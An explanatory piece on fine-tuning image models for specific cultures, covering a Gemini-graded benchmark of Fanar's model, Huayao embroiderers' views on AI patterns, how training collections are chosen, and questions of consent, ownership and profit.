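Their test has 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arab and Islamic life. Each model made one picture per prompt, and Gemini graded it from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria. The table shows the average across all 12 criteria, along with two of the five group scores.

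| Model | Overall | Follows the prompt | Fits the culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 78.32 | 72.70 | 78.90 |
| Fanar's model | 83.76 | 78.35 | 85.49 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 84.08 | 83.52 | 78.59 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 92.56 | 96.94 | 85.15 |

Fine-tuning raised the cultural score substantially, by 6.6 points over the original model, but the fine-tuned model leads ChatGPT by only a third of a point. Abbas and colleagues report that repeating the grading changes the averages by less than 0.1, but Gemini, which did the grading, could still make the same mistakes every time. No people scored the pictures.

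One of the prompts asks for two Qatari men playing backgammon in a *majlis*, a sitting room for guests. The cultural criteria cover clothing and modesty, Islamic context and general fit with Arab culture. None of the 12 criteria is specifically about actions, so a picture with the right clothes and coffee pot could score well even if the game on the board was impossible.

### What the embroiderers want from AI

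Fanar's developers decided what their model should do better, whereas Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked ten Huayao embroiderers in Hunan. *Toward a culturally situated perspective* describes their sessions with the embroiderers, which first used general systems such as ChatGPT and later a LoRA add-on. In the later sessions, eight of the women could start from a description, a photograph or a step-by-step layout.

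The women wanted the animals to look alive. Even in embroidery, what a figure is doing can matter as much as how it looks. One woman said, "A rabbit should be jumping or eating grass, not sitting still." Another wanted a sow to lower her head towards her piglets to show affection.

They also wanted local subjects. When a request for a dog produced a Chihuahua, one woman called it "a foreign one". Results from photographs of nearby plants, animals and landscapes felt more familiar than those from written prompts.

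Six of the women hoped AI could continue an unfinished design when they ran out of ideas. The systems did this badly because they failed to identify how the existing parts fit together. The step-by-step layout suited the women better, since they normally place the main figures first, then smaller ones, then the motifs that fill the gaps.

The women treated the generated patterns as drafts. When they took them home to stitch, nearly all added traditional motifs such as the Stone Flower, which represents round patches of moss on rock. In *Preliminary Explorations of Generative AI and the Embodied Embroidery*, Bryan-Kinns, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that AI can support new ideas but that refinement by hand and local detail remain essential. The two studies share some fieldwork, so neither independently confirms the other.

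An embroiderer can add a Stone Flower while she works, but nobody has the same chance to correct a finished picture of a game. A child who opens a schoolbook sees the fingers as the model drew them, even if they are wrong.

### Whose version becomes the standard

Fine-tuning can replace one default with another, and the people who choose the examples largely decide what the new one is.

| Collection | Who chose the pictures | Where they came from |
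|---|---|---|
| Huayao patterns | Design researchers | Fieldwork, books and a digital museum |
| CCUB | People who had lived in the country for at least five years | Google searches and their own photographs |
| *CRAFT* | The developers and their reviewers | The open web |
| Fanar | The developers' search terms and automatic filters | Google Images and Flickr |

Seemingly minor rules for selecting pictures can have large effects. *CRAFT* told its reviewers to reject "homemade" pictures along with blurry and overexposed ones, but a family snapshot may be the only photograph of a village game. Subjects with no good pictures were to get separate treatment. The reviewers could also accept pictures containing elements of other post-Soviet cultures, so a Georgian or Kazakh custom could enter a collection of Russian culture, and the model might learn to blend the cultures.

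Fanar's model more reliably draws men in a *thobe*, a long robe, and a *ghutra*, a headcloth, when a prompt describes an Arab setting. Abbas and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it surely is for many scenes in Qatar. But it would be a new mistake in much of Beirut or Tunis, where few men dress that way.

A collection also records a changing tradition at one moment. One artisan in Yuan and colleagues' earlier study said there was no such thing as a "Huayao-style tiger", and that she stitches the tigers she sees on television. The artisans allow this freedom with the main figures, but regard certain filler motifs as symbols of their people that nobody should change. Even so, a simplified style became popular in the 1970s, and the older forms had returned by the 1990s. An add-on trained on skirts from the late 1970s would have learned the simplified style as the standard. Many older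 pieces cannot be collected at all because the Huayao traditionally buried them.

Separate captions could help the model learn both variants of Suten, for example "Suten, Pati, hands beside the shoulders" and "Suten, hands behind the head". If the photographs were all captioned just "Suten", the model might mix the two or draw whichever had more photographs.

### Consent, ownership and profit

Permission to take or publish a photograph doesn't necessarily cover training a model on it. The Huayao embroiderers who worked with Bryan-Kinns and colleagues agreed that research publications could use their names, images and embroidery. A company that wanted to sell patterns made with the resulting add-on would surely need to ask them again.

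More people can have an interest in a picture taken from the web. Abbas and colleagues print an example of the information they record about each picture, for one from a cycling awards ceremony. It names a rider and a sheikh, mentions a young girl, and credits Getty Images and the photographer. The filters reject visible logos, so they may have removed this picture before training. Even in CCUB, where local people chose the pictures, some of those they found through Google presumably belonged to strangers.

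Ownership is more pressing because money is at stake. A hand-stitched Huayao skirt takes one to two years to make and costs about 20,000 yuan, while a machine-woven one costs about 800. One artisan looked forward to machines weaving the generated patterns because stitching is so slow. Another, officially recognised as a bearer of the tradition, asked, "what is there left for us to create?" Yuan and colleagues warn that businesses could sell the generated patterns without the community's approval, and call for rules that give communities control over their data and a say in how developers build and use the models.

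The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for such decisions in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to the open data movement, which focuses on making data easy to find and reuse and less on who has power over it. Under CARE, an Indigenous community could ask who benefits from an add-on and refuse to supply the pictures.

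UNESCO supports both the use of AI and limits on it. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages countries to use AI, where appropriate, to preserve living heritage, with the public taking part. Its 2015 ethical principles for living heritage call for free, prior, sustained and informed consent, and for respect for customs that restrict access, even if the public then sees less. Neither document is binding on developers. The 2015 principles also predate today's image models, so they don't specify what "sustained" consent means after training, when a developer can't simply remove one family's photographs from the model.

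### The cost of holding material back

Refusing to contribute also carries a risk, because the model will still draw something. If the people who play Suten keep their photographs private, a model may learn the game from illustrations with elephants. *CRAFT* similarly argues that teaching a model cultural features may be less risky than treating them mainly as stereotypes to remove, because a model without them falls back on international or Western defaults.

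This argument is fairly strong for a playground game that anyone may watch. It is much weaker for a ceremony that outsiders aren't supposed to see, because an accurate picture could do more harm than a wrong one. It would be better for the model to decline requests for pictures of such a ceremony. Some participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested the same response for subjects the model lacks information about.

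LoRA offers a possible compromise. A school or village association could train an add-on, keep the file and let a textbook publisher use it for one book. The pictures would never have to enter a general collection, and the publisher could pay for each use. The millions of people who use a commercial model without the add-on would not benefit. The school or association would also have to trust the publisher, because anyone who receives the file can copy it.
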